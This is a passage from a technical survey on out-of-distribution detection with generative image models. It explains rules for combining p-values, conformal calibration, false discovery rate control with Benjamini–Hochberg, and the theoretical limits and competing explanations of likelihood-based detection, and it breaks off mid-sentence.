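If the null is true and p is uniform between 0 and 1, then −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The sum of k independent terms of this form, X², follows one with 2k degrees of freedom. For two p-values with product q, the combined p-value is q(1 − ln q). The image with p-values 0.10 and 0.02 has X² = 12.43 and a combined p-value of 0.014, which is smaller than either. If the tests are independent, this makes sense because two pieces of moderate evidence are together stronger than one.

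The harmonic mean is an alternative for tests that may be dependent. Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, derives it from averaging over competing models. For two equally weighted p-values it is

$$\frac{2p_1p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

which gives 0.033 for the example. Wilson notes that reading this number directly as a p-value is slightly too lenient. With two independent tests, a nominal 5% rule flags 5.5% of clean inputs, and a nominal 1% rule flags 1.03%.

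Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) gives the formula for two tests as 1 − (1 − min(p₁, p₂))². This is the probability that at least one of two independent uniform numbers is no larger than the observed minimum, and it equals 0.040 here. The table compares the three rules on other pairs of p-values.

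| p-values | Fisher | Harmonic mean | Tippett |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.098 |
| 0.01 and 0.90 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Fisher's method gives the smallest combined p-value when both tests show some evidence. When only one does, the other test's p-value dilutes that evidence, and the image in the last row narrowly passes at the 5% level. More generally, as *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) describes, Fisher's method is asymptotically optimal for independent tests but can have poor power if only some of the p-values carry a signal.

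No rule is best against every source. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) reports that any rule that increases with each p-value is optimal against some alternative. Wilson recommends the harmonic mean when only one of several alternatives can be true. The two Gaussian examples resemble that situation because only one test raises an alarm in each. However, the evidence in these examples is so strong that Fisher's method would normally detect both sources too.

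Fisher's method also makes the missing "add one" in Bergamin and colleagues' p-values more serious, because a single p-value of 0 makes the combined p-value 0, whatever the other p-value is. With the corrected formula and 3,000 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,001, and combining it with a p-value of 1 gives 0.003.

### Is the independence assumption true?

If the two tests are identical, Fisher's method counts the same evidence twice. A nominal 5% test then flags 9.3% of clean inputs, and a nominal 1% test flags 3.6%. Tippett's method is conservative in this case, flagging 2.5% at the nominal 5% level. Even under the worst dependence between two tests, its false positive rate at that level is at most 5.06%.

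Bergamin and colleagues report a correlation of −0.014 between the score and typicality statistics on clean images, for a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, as evidence that the two are independent. But correlation measures only linear dependence. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian, an input's typicality statistic T is an exact function of its score statistic S_S, yet their correlation is only about 0.12, because T is large when S_S is either very large or very small. In 3,072 dimensions, the correlation falls to about 0.02.

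Fisher's method adds the logarithms of p-values, so the correlation between these logarithms is more relevant than the correlation between the raw statistics. In the same Gaussian, the logarithms have a correlation of about 0.4, even though the raw statistics are nearly uncorrelated. As a result, a nominal 5% Fisher test on one input flags about 7% of clean inputs, and a nominal 1% test flags about 3%.

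Bergamin and colleagues provide better evidence with a histogram of X² on clean images, for a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST. The values appear to follow the chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. This checks the assumption on the X² statistic itself, but only by eye and for one model. A histogram also shows little about the far tail, which determines the false positive rate at strict significance levels.

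Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, who combine OOD scores for image classifiers, expect dependence instead. An image that looks ordinary to one useful score will probably look ordinary to others. They use a correction that Morton Brown proposed in 1975, which replaces the chi-squared distribution with a rescaled one, c·χ²(k′), that matches the mean and variance of X² on clean data:

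$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X^2)}{2\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]}, \qquad k' = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X^2)}$$

For two independent tests, the mean is 4 and the variance is 8, so c = 1 and k′ = 4, as in Fisher's original method. If the tests are identical, the variance is 16, so c = 2 and k′ = 2. The correction is exact in this case but approximate in general. It changes the p-values but not the order of the images, so the AUROC stays the same.

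### Rules that allow any dependence

Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, look for rules that combine several p-values into one valid p-value, however the tests depend on each other. The simplest is the Bonferroni rule, which multiplies the smallest of k p-values by k. They show that twice the arithmetic mean is always valid, and that twice the geometric mean is valid for two tests. For p-values of 0.10 and 0.02, the three rules give 0.040, 0.120 and 0.089.

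Fisher's statistic depends only on the geometric mean of the p-values, as *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) points out. The geometric mean here is 0.045. Fisher's method assumes the tests are independent and gives a combined p-value of 0.014. The geometric-mean rule that allows any dependence gives 0.089, about six times as much. With two tests there is no reason to use that rule, because Bonferroni multiplies the smallest p-value by the same factor of two, and the smallest p-value is never larger than the geometric mean.

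*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) applies rules of this kind to specialized language models. It computes a p-value for each of several layers by switching off some of the layer's units, then combines the p-values. Layers of the same network are unlikely to be independent, so a guarantee that doesn't assume independence is useful. However, the Bonferroni multiplier grows with the number of layers, so if only one layer has a small p-value, it must be even smaller for the combined test to reject when more layers are used.

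### Calibrating the combined score

The 2026 noise-space test of Bomatter and colleagues avoids the problem by learning how the combined score behaves on clean data. The score is the larger of the two statistics' quantiles:

$$S = \max\left(\hat F_{AD}(S_{AD}),\; \hat F_{CV}(S_{CV})\right)$$

where each F̂ is the share of clean calibration inputs with a statistic at or below the given value. An input in the top 5% on either statistic has S of at least 0.95. If the two are independent, 9.75% of clean inputs reach that value, so S itself is not a calibrated quantile.

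To correct this, they split the calibration set in two and use the first half to estimate the two quantile curves. They then compute S for every input in the second half and flag a new input if its S is in the top 5% of those values. The threshold is near 0.975 if the statistics are independent and near 0.95 if they are identical. Computing it from the second half gives the right value in either case, without needing to know how the statistics are related.

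In their experiment on CIFAR-10, Tippett's method was only slightly more conservative than this procedure, which suggests that the Anderson–Darling and spectrum statistics are not strongly dependent. When they then combined the Anderson–Darling statistic with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures nearly the same thing, Tippett's method became much too conservative, while the split procedure still gave the intended false positive rate.

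Bomatter and colleagues also prove a bound. With n calibration inputs split equally, the false positive rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data, at most

$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

For n = 5,000 and 95% confidence, the two added terms are 0.118 and 0.027, a total of about 0.146. The bound therefore guarantees only that a nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of at most 19.6%, which is too weak to be useful. Reducing the total to 0.01 would take about a million calibration inputs.

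The bound is far too pessimistic. Its larger term covers errors in the quantile curves, because the proof compares the estimated score with an ideal one that uses perfect curves. An operator doesn't need the ideal score. Once the first half has fixed the curves, S is a fixed function of the input, and an operator can rank it directly among the values in the second half. The exchangeability proof then applies, so the p-value is valid whatever errors the curves contain, and those errors can only reduce the test's power.

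With 2,500 inputs in the second half, the false positive rate of a 5% test averages 5.0% over possible calibration sets and is below 5.8% for about 95% of them. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that conformal p-values can be built around any score function. So an operator who prefers Fisher's method can compute X² for each input in the second half and rank the new image's X² among those values, instead of using the chi-squared table. The resulting p-value is valid even if the tests are dependent, although the dependence affects power.

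The split may not be necessary. Bomatter and colleagues found that taking the quantile curves from training data hardly changed detection, with an AUROC of 0.948 instead of 0.946 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. An operator could take the curves from training data and keep all 5,000 calibration inputs for the final ranking.

Taking the largest quantile has a drawback at strict significance levels, because any input that exceeds the whole reference set on either statistic gets S = 1, no matter how extreme it is. In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiment, 18 images tied at this maximum. With 2,500 inputs in each half, about two clean inputs in the second half would also reach it, so the smallest possible p-value would be about 3/2,501 instead of 1/2,501.

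### Combining statistics that have no direction

Fisher's method and the largest quantile both require specifying which values of each statistic are evidence against the null. Density-of-states estimation (DoSE), the method of Morningstar and colleagues, does not, because unusually small and unusually large values both have low density among clean images. This suits quantities such as a flow's log-determinant, for which neither small nor large values are obviously evidence of an out-of-distribution input.

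DoSE adds up the statistics' log-densities, which treats the statistics as independent. This is wrong for a flow, because one of the three statistics is the sum of the other two. Morningstar and colleagues therefore also offer a version that uses a one-class support vector machine to draw a boundary around the clean data, taking all the statistics jointly. The error in the simpler version affects only how well it ranks images, and an operator can still calibrate the total on held-out data.

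Bergamin and colleagues object that DoSE ignores useful information when the direction is known. Results from Bomatter and colleagues support this objection. They combined the two noise-space statistics, which both have a clear direction in theory. Adding log-densities instead of taking the largest quantile lowered the CIFAR-10 model's AUROC from 0.946 to 0.915 against SVHN and from 0.671 to 0.615 against CelebA. However, DoSE has the advantage if the assumed direction is wrong for a particular model.

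### The 2022 image experiments

Bergamin and colleagues tested the combination of typicality and the diagonal score statistic on five models for each training collection: two PixelCNN++ models, two Glow models trained with different algorithms, and a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of hidden codes. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on FashionMNIST, with MNIST as the OOD data. The density column adds the log-densities of the same two statistics, as DoSE does. In the last column, the test is applied to two images from the same source at once.

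| Model | Typicality | Score | Fisher | Density | Fisher, two images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ (dropout) | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 | 0.993 |
| PixelCNN++ (no dropout) | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| Glow (RMSProp) | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 | 0.919 |
| Glow (Adam) | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.875 | 0.971 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.950 | 0.984 |

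For the PixelCNN++ with dropout (a training technique that randomly switches off units), combining the score and typicality tests with Fisher's method clearly beat using either test alone. For the Glow model trained with RMSProp, it lowered the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.860, because typicality did no better than chance and Fisher's method gave it the same weight as the score test. For example, if an OOD image has a score p-value of 0.02 and a typicality p-value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the score test flags it at the 5% level, but Fisher's method misses it 56% of the time. The harmonic mean is less sensitive to such noise and reached 0.885 on this model, but Fisher's method beat it on the other four.

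The results for the hierarchical VAE are less certain than they look in the table. An appendix lists a typicality AUROC of 0.834 and a combined AUROC of 0.971 for what appears to be the same model. When Bergamin and colleagues trained five such models, the averages were 0.506 and 0.922, much closer to the figures in the table.

With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, typicality was usually the stronger statistic.

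| Model | Typicality | Score | Fisher | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ (trained by the team) | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| PixelCNN++ (downloaded) | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
| Glow (RMSProp) | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| Glow (Adam) | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 | 0.818 |

Fisher's method beat its better component test on three of the five models and trailed it by less than 0.01 AUROC on the other two. Those two gaps are too small to matter much, because two checkpoints of one model can differ by much more. Across five retrained hierarchical VAEs, the combination averaged 0.884 and typicality averaged 0.871, the reverse of their order in the table. Testing two images at once raised the combination's AUROC to 0.780 and 0.823 for the two PixelCNN++ models.

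With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the combination did slightly better than either component for all five models, but both components were weak and its AUROC was only between 0.55 and 0.59. Even with two images, no method exceeded 0.63.

For CelebA, the result depended on how the photographs were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. With the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 using RMSProp, the combined AUROC was 0.540 for bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels, and 0.939 for nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies single pixels and leaves the image sharper. The AUROC of the plain likelihood also rose, from 0.534 to 0.936. The resizing method probably explains much of the disagreement between published results for this pair, and a high AUROC may be due more to the resizing than to the faces.

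Bergamin and colleagues also tried Gaussian mixtures, which model the distribution of pixels as a weighted sum of Gaussians. For a mixture of 50 Gaussians trained on CIFAR-10, the score test had an AUROC of 0.351 against SVHN, so house numbers tended to have smaller score statistics than clean photographs. The typicality test alone had an AUROC of 0.676, and combining the two tests with Fisher's method lowered it to 0.610. Adding log-densities instead gave 0.657, since this method doesn't assume that only large scores are suspicious. Bergamin and colleagues attribute the failure to the mixture modelling photographs poorly. Calibration on clean data doesn't reveal when a test ranks out-of-distribution inputs as less suspicious than clean ones.

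One bad test matters less when it is combined with many others. Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 OOD scores for a classifier trained on ImageNet and tested the combinations on eight OOD collections. Fisher's method had the highest average AUROC, 0.898, compared with 0.884 for the best single score and 0.885 for Tippett's method. The worst score averaged 0.696, yet removing it did not necessarily help. The best subset of four scores reached 0.914, but choosing that subset required the OOD data.

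## Testing many inputs and limiting false discoveries

A valid p-value limits how often a test flags clean inputs, but an operator who screens many inputs also needs to know how many of the flags are correct. Suppose 10,000 images arrive, 100 of them OOD, and a test at level 0.01 has a power of 0.5. It flags about 50 of the OOD images and about 99 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about two-thirds of the flags are false alarms even though every p-value is valid.

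This share depends on how common OOD images are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were OOD, the same test would flag about 500 of them correctly and 90 other images falsely, so 15% of its flags would be wrong. With ten OOD images, 95% would be wrong. A stricter level removes false alarms but also some correct flags, and the operator can't work out the right level without knowing how many OOD images there are.

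### The false discovery rate

Let R be the number of inputs that a procedure flags and V the number of those that are clean. The false discovery proportion is V/R, or zero if the procedure flags nothing, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value. The false positive rate is V divided by the total number of clean inputs. In the example, the false positive rate is 99/9,900 = 1%, and the false discovery proportion is 99/149 = 66%. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain the false discovery proportion as the share of work wasted when a person has to check every flagged image.

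Bergamin and colleagues correctly define the FDR as the share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses. But when they apply it, they write that controlling the FDR keeps "the rate of inliers that are classified as outliers" below α. That is the false positive rate, which a plain threshold on valid p-values already controls.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method for controlling the FDR in 1995. It has three steps:

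1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the inputs with the k smallest p-values. If there is no such k, flag nothing.

Suppose ten images have p-values of 0.002, 0.013, 0.034, 0.036, 0.062, 0.085, 0.35, 0.52, 0.74 and 0.93, and α is 0.10. The table compares the first six with their limits.

| k | p-value | Limit αk/m | At or below the limit? |
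|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.085 | 0.06 | no |

The last four p-values are also above their limits, so k = 4 and the procedure flags four images. The third p-value is above its limit, but the procedure still flags that image because the fourth p-value is within its limit. Flagging every image with a p-value up to 0.10 would flag six, and the Bonferroni rule, which compares each p-value with α/m = 0.01, would flag one.

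The limits come from an estimate of the false discovery proportion. If all m inputs were clean, about mt would have p-values at or below a cutoff t. Dividing mt by the number of inputs flagged at that cutoff estimates the fraction of flags that are false. At t = 0.036 the estimate is 0.36/4 = 9%, and at t = 0.062 it is 0.62/5 = 12%. The procedure uses the largest cutoff at which the estimate is at most α.

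The procedure counts all m inputs as clean, which overstates the number of false flags. The FDR is therefore at most π₀α, where π₀ is the share of inputs that are clean. Storey's correction estimates π₀ from the large p-values, which mostly belong to clean inputs, and runs the procedure at level α divided by the estimate. In the example, three p-values are above 0.5, so the estimate of π₀ is (1 + 3)/(10 × 0.5) = 0.8. The level rises to 0.125, and the procedure also flags the fifth image.

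The procedure needs all the p-values at once, so an operator might run it on each day's images together. Variants exist for inputs that arrive one at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that they are more conservative because they test each input before later p-values are available.

### One calibration set for all the p-values

Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumed independent p-values. Rank-based p-values computed from one calibration set are not independent, because a calibration set with few unusual images lowers all the p-values.

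Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values of any two clean inputs have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration inputs. For n = 3,000 this is about 0.0003, but its effect adds up over many pairs. In the stream of 10,000 images, the number of false flags at level 0.01 has a standard deviation of about 20 with 3,000 shared calibration images, compared with about 10 if the p-values were independent.

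Some methods fail under this dependence, including Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of many inputs to test whether any of them is OOD. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, its false positive rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%. The rate approaches 50% as the ratio of test to calibration inputs grows.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works because the p-values have a form of positive dependence called positive regression dependence on a subset. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the definition. Call a set of p-value lists nondecreasing if raising any entry of a list in the set gives another list in the set. The condition holds if, for every such set, the probability that the p-values fall in it never decreases as the p-value of a clean input increases. Loosely, a large p-value for one clean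 input never makes small p-values elsewhere more likely. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the procedure keeps the FDR at or below π₀α under this condition.

Bates and colleagues prove that rank-based p-values meet the condition if the statistic has a continuous distribution and the clean inputs are independent of each other and of the calibration data. They also prove that Storey's correction remains valid for these p-values, although it can fail under other forms of positive dependence. Deng and Fu extend the result for the basic procedure to statistics with ties, if the tester breaks ties with a separate random number for each input.

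Changing how the p-values are built can remove the dependence that the plain procedure requires. Wu and colleagues use similarity-based p-values that are each valid but lack this dependence, so they replace the plain procedure with a more elaborate one that recomputes the p-values for every input tested.

### Too few calibration inputs for many tests

With 3,000 calibration images, no rank-based p-value can be below 1/3,001, or about 0.00033. With 10,000 tests at α = 0.05, the limit for a single flag is 0.000005. The limit for k flags first reaches 1/3,001 at k = 67, so the procedure flags either nothing or at least 67 images. In general, the smallest possible number of flags is

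$$\left\lceil \frac{m}{(n+1)\,\alpha} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The 67 images need not all have the smallest p-value. For example, 134 images with p-values of at most 2/3,001 would also be enough.

The detector in the stream example can't reach this number. It detects half of the 100 OOD images at level 0.01, so at the much stricter level of 1/3,001 it detects at most about 50, along with about three clean images. The procedure will therefore almost always flag nothing. If only 50 of the 10,000 images were OOD, even a perfect detector would rarely lead to any flags. Splitting the stream into smaller batches doesn't help on average, because the procedure must still flag at least 0.67% of a batch to flag anything in it.

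Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, give a rule for the size of the calibration set. Let k be the number of OOD inputs that the procedure would detect if it had exact p-values. To get close to that power, an operator needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{m}{k\,\alpha}$$

calibration inputs. For 10,000 tests at α = 0.05, this is 4,000 if 50 OOD inputs are detectable and 200,000 if only one is. If half of all inputs are detectable, 40 calibration inputs are enough. They also prove that when n is much smaller than m, no procedure can control the FDR and match the power of exact p-values for every kind of data.

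Astronomers have obtained the large calibration sets they need from the data under test. Mary and Roquain describe a search for faint galaxies in which the candidates were about 3.3 million local peaks in telescope data. The calibration set was the local dips with their signs reversed, on the assumption that noise produces dips and peaks of similar size.

Random tie-breaking removes the lower limit on p-values, so the procedure can flag some images again. If 53 images have larger statistics than all 3,000 calibration images, the procedure flags at least one of them about 80% of the time. The FDR guarantee holds, but which of the 53 get flagged is random.

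### The 2022 experiment

Bergamin and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values from their combined typicality and score test. They mixed in-distribution and OOD test images, then plotted the share of in-distribution images flagged and the share of OOD images missed against α.

For a model trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, both error rates were low at small values of α, so the procedure had useful power. The share of clean images flagged stayed below α, which the paper treats as evidence that the correction worked. This share is the false positive rate, so it doesn't directly test control of the false discovery rate. However, the two rates are close when OOD images are about as common as clean ones and the test finds most of them. For example, flagging 5% of 7,000 clean images and 80% of 7,000 OOD images would give a false discovery proportion of 5.9%.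 The resolution limit is also harmless in such a mixture, but not in a stream with 1% OOD images.

The model trained on CIFAR-10 did much worse. At every level below 0.2, the procedure flagged only five images, all in-distribution. With 7,000 in-distribution test images, the false positive rate was 0.07%, but the false discovery proportion was 100%. Bergamin and colleagues say that the type I error is still low and that the problem is the missed OOD images.

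The p-values were computed without the "add one" correction, which probably explains the five flags. An image that exceeds all 3,000 calibration images on either statistic gets a combined p-value of zero, which is below any positive threshold. About 4.7 such cases are expected among 7,000 clean images tested on two statistics. If the two statistics are independent, at least one case occurs in about nine runs out of ten, so the FDR can be far above α when the OOD images are less extreme. With the corrected formula, one extreme statistic is rarely enough for a flag, because flagging five of more than 10,000 images requires combined p-values below 0.0001, even at α = 0.2.

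### The average and the actual share

Even when the procedure works, the FDR is an average over calibration sets and test inputs. Bates and colleagues measured how much the error rate varies between calibration sets on tabular data. They used isolation forests, which are not generative models, and test sets with 10% outliers. For each random split of the clean data into training, calibration and test parts, they averaged the false discovery proportion over 100 test sets. The table shows results at α = 0.2 with Storey's correction, for ordinary p-values and for adjusted p-values that hold for at least 90% of calibration sets.

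| Dataset | Ordinary: mean FDR | Ordinary: 90th percentile | Ordinary: power | Adjusted: mean FDR | Adjusted: 90th percentile | Adjusted: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.196 | 0.228 | 0.981 | 0.163 | 0.198 | 0.980 |
| Credit card | 0.191 | 0.228 | 0.679 | 0.162 | 0.202 | 0.611 |
| Digits | 0.202 | 0.266 | 0.417 | 0.052 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Mammography | 0.187 | 0.286 | 0.176 | 0.056 | 0.170 | 0.059 |
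| Cover | 0.099 | 0.297 | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.148 | 0.006 |

With ordinary p-values, the mean was close to or below 0.2 on every dataset, but an unlucky split could give nearly 0.3. The adjustment mostly fixed this. It hardly affected power where detection was easy, but it cut power by more than three quarters on the digits. It also makes the resolution limit stricter. With 3,000 calibration images and 10,000 tests at α = 0.05, one version raises the minimum number of flags from 67 to 307.

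The adjusted p-values still control an average over test sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the actual share of false flags in the batch at hand. The method uses the fact that the p-values of clean inputs depend only on ranks, so their joint distribution is the same for any model and any data, provided the clean inputs are exchangeable and have no ties. One can therefore simulate it:

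1. Draw n + m random numbers between 0 and 1, and use the first n as the calibration set to compute p-values for the other m.
2. Record the share of these p-values at or below each cutoff t.
3. Repeat this many times and find a curve G(t) that lies above the whole recorded curve in, say, 90% of the simulations.

With 90% confidence, the number of false flags is then at most mG(t) at every cutoff at once. Dividing this by the number of flags gives a bound on the false discovery proportion. For the stream example at the single cutoff of 0.01, a simulation of this kind would give an upper bound of about 127 false flags. With 149 flags, the operator could say with 90% confidence that at most 85% are false.

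Two refinements tighten the bound. If at most five of the 40 flags at a strict cutoff are false, then at most 25 of the 60 flags at a looser cutoff can be false, because the looser cutoff adds only 20 flags. The p-values also limit how many inputs can be clean, because clean inputs should produce many large p-values. In a simulation with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 test inputs, a tenth of them outliers, the refined bound stayed above the true proportion of false flags at every cutoff in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90.

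Because the bound covers all cutoffs, an operator can choose one after seeing the results. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee doesn't cover such a choice. In an experiment on selecting promising drug candidates, the analyst started at α = 0.05 and raised it in steps of 0.05 until the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected at least 5% of the candidates. The final α understated the actual share of false selections, while the new bound stayed above it. But a bound for all cutoffs can be loose at any particular one, including the one Benjamini–Hochberg picks.

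## What the tests can and cannot detect

Every guarantee so far concerns clean inputs. A test that ignores the image and flags one in twenty inputs at random has valid p-values, but it detects only 5% of house numbers. A test that uses the image can do better on some OOD sources, but no test does better on all of them.

### No test beats chance against every source

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove this for any statistic φ computed from a single input, even one that uses perfect knowledge of the clean distribution P. Their only condition is that different inputs can share a value of φ, as normally happens when one number summarizes 3,072 pixel values. There is then a source Q, different from P, against which every test based on φ has power equal to its false positive rate. The proof constructs Q:

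1. Split a draw from P into two stages. The first stage draws a value t of the statistic. The second draws an input from those with φ(x) = t.
2. For each t, choose a group of these inputs that holds a share a of their probability, where a is neither 0 nor 1.
3. Give Q the same first stage as P. In the second stage, multiply the probability of the group by some λ between 0 and 1, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The group's share is now λa/(λa + 1 − a), which is less than a, so Q differs from P.
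4. The first stage hasn't changed, so φ has the same distribution under P and Q. Whatever values of φ lead to a flag, they are equally common under both. Power therefore equals the false positive rate at every level, and the AUROC is 0.5.

In the brightness example, the statistic |x − 100|/5 has the same value for a dark photograph and an equally unusual bright one. With the dark photographs as the group and λ = ½, two-thirds of the photographs from Q are brighter than average, but a 5% test still flags 5% of all photographs from Q. Combining tests doesn't avoid the problem, because the combined score is another φ. The proof also works if φ is a list of numbers, such as one gradient norm per layer, provided that different images can have the same list.

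No test beats another with the same false positive rate against every source. If the two tests flag different regions, each flags some inputs that the other passes. When a source produces only inputs that the first test flags and the second passes, the first flags every input and the second flags none, and another source could reverse this result.

The theorem doesn't imply that an operator will ever meet such a Q. The Q in the brightness example is hardly worth detecting, but an undetectable source can look very different from the clean data. Zhang and colleagues start with a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and move every point to the diagonal line without changing its distance from the origin. The distribution of log-densities stays the same, so neither Bishop's threshold nor the typicality test can detect the change from single points. The score test can't either if the unknown parameter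 is the mean, because its statistic is then the squared distance from the origin.

Someone who uses the score test assumes that OOD inputs have larger scaled gradients than clean ones, meaning that a small change to the parameters would raise their likelihood unusually fast. In the diagonal version of Bergamin and colleagues, each parameter has a ratio, which is its average squared gradient on OOD inputs divided by its average squared gradient on clean training inputs. The average OOD statistic exceeds the clean one only if these ratios average more than 1 over all the parameters. An OOD source can belong to the model family and still give small scores, as a narrow brightness source does. The assumption also failed for the Gaussian mixture trained on CIFAR-10, whose score statistics tended to be smaller for house numbers than for clean photographs.

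### Is the model wrong, or the statistic?

Models trained on CIFAR-10 assign high likelihoods to images of house numbers, and researchers disagree about why. According to the typical-set explanation, the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs may also have a high density at these images. Such images would still almost never occur, because they occupy so little volume, like the region around the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian. In that case, the model could be right, and the tester should keep it but replace the likelihood with a statistic such as typicality.

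Wang and colleagues support this view with their white-noise test, which separates many OOD images using the same models whose likelihoods fail. They also doubt that a defect of deep networks causes the failure, because the likelihood of their linear model fails in the same way. However, a linear model describes photographs very poorly, so its failure is equally consistent with both kinds of model being wrong.

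Zhang and colleagues think the models are wrong. They object that the typical-set explanation requires the supports to overlap, so the CIFAR-10 distribution could in principle produce an image of a house number. No test can perfectly separate two sources with overlapping densities, but the unavoidable error can be tiny, so the objection does little to weaken the explanation. For example, the typicality test almost perfectly separates the 100-dimensional standard Gaussian from a narrow Gaussian around the origin, even though the two overlap.

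Overlap also allows a wrong model to detect better than the true one. To show this, Zhang and colleagues treated a published Glow model as the true source and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted new samples worse than the true model, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45. But its likelihood had a higher AUROC against CelebA, at 0.98 compared with 0.96. This can happen because the best statistic, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is a ratio of two densities, and an error in the clean density can by chance bring the likelihood closer to that ratio.

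Their objection to the typical set itself is more serious. If 100 coins each land heads with probability 0.75, the typical set contains sequences with about 75 heads and excludes the sequence of 100 heads. Yet the all-heads sequence is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those 75-head sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher probability. So small size and high probability can't be the reason for preferring the typical set.

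The typicality test also rests on an assumption about the alternative. A sequence of 100 heads has an obvious pattern, while the removed sequence may have none. That is a good reason to flag the all-heads sequence, but it comes from a belief about what OOD sources produce, not from a property of the coins.

### How a small error can reverse the ranking

Zhang and colleagues argue that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would not produce a house number even in infinitely many samples. The two supports would then be disjoint, and any probability a model gives to house numbers would be an error. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

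The error can be very small. Suppose there are a million clean images, all equally likely, and 100 OOD images with true probability zero. A model takes one ten-thousandth of the total probability from the clean images and spreads it evenly over the OOD images. Each OOD image now has probability 0.000001, slightly more than each clean image, so the likelihood ranks every OOD image above every clean one. The average log-likelihood on clean data falls by only 0.0001, and one in 10,000 samples from the model is an OOD image.

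The real gap is much larger. Glow's average log-likelihood is about 3,300 bits higher on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 photographs, so in the same simplified setting, clean images would have to outnumber house numbers by a factor of at least 2^3,300. This is possible because there are 2^24,576 colour images of this size, and many more of them are textured than smooth.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a better solution exists by training a PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST images and lower that of MNIST digits. Over five training runs, the average AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of new clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The architecture can therefore represent a model that fits almost as well and assigns the digits lower likelihoods, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

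This doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides agree that digits have almost no total probability under the clothing distribution, and so would expect a model to be able to lower the density it assigns to digits with little loss of fit. Clean data provide almost no information about the density in regions that clean inputs never reach. The practical advice does differ, because if estimation error is the cause, testers should look for models and training objectives that push probability away from OOD regions. Zhang and colleagues regard typicality as a correction for a known error in the models, which explains why it can work even if the typical-set explanation is wrong.

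### The entropy explanation

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, apply to the OOD source Q the same decomposition that splits the average log-likelihood of clean data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - H(Q)$$

A source can have a high average likelihood because it is close to the model or because its entropy is low. The brightness example shows this with a perfect model. Clean photographs have an entropy of 3.03 and a divergence of zero, so their average log-density is −3.03. The narrow source, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, has a divergence of 1.13 but an entropy of only 1.42. Its average log-density is −2.55, higher than that of the clean photographs.

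OOD inputs can have a higher average log-likelihood than clean inputs even if many individual OOD inputs score lower, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound for individual pairs. Let μ be the amount by which the OOD average exceeds the clean average, and let σ² be the sum of the log-likelihood's variances on OOD and clean inputs. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random OOD input has a higher likelihood than a random clean one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². If μ is three times σ, this probability is at least 8/9, or about 89%.

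Their explanation favours likelihood ratios. If r is the density of a rival model R, the entropy of the incoming data cancels:

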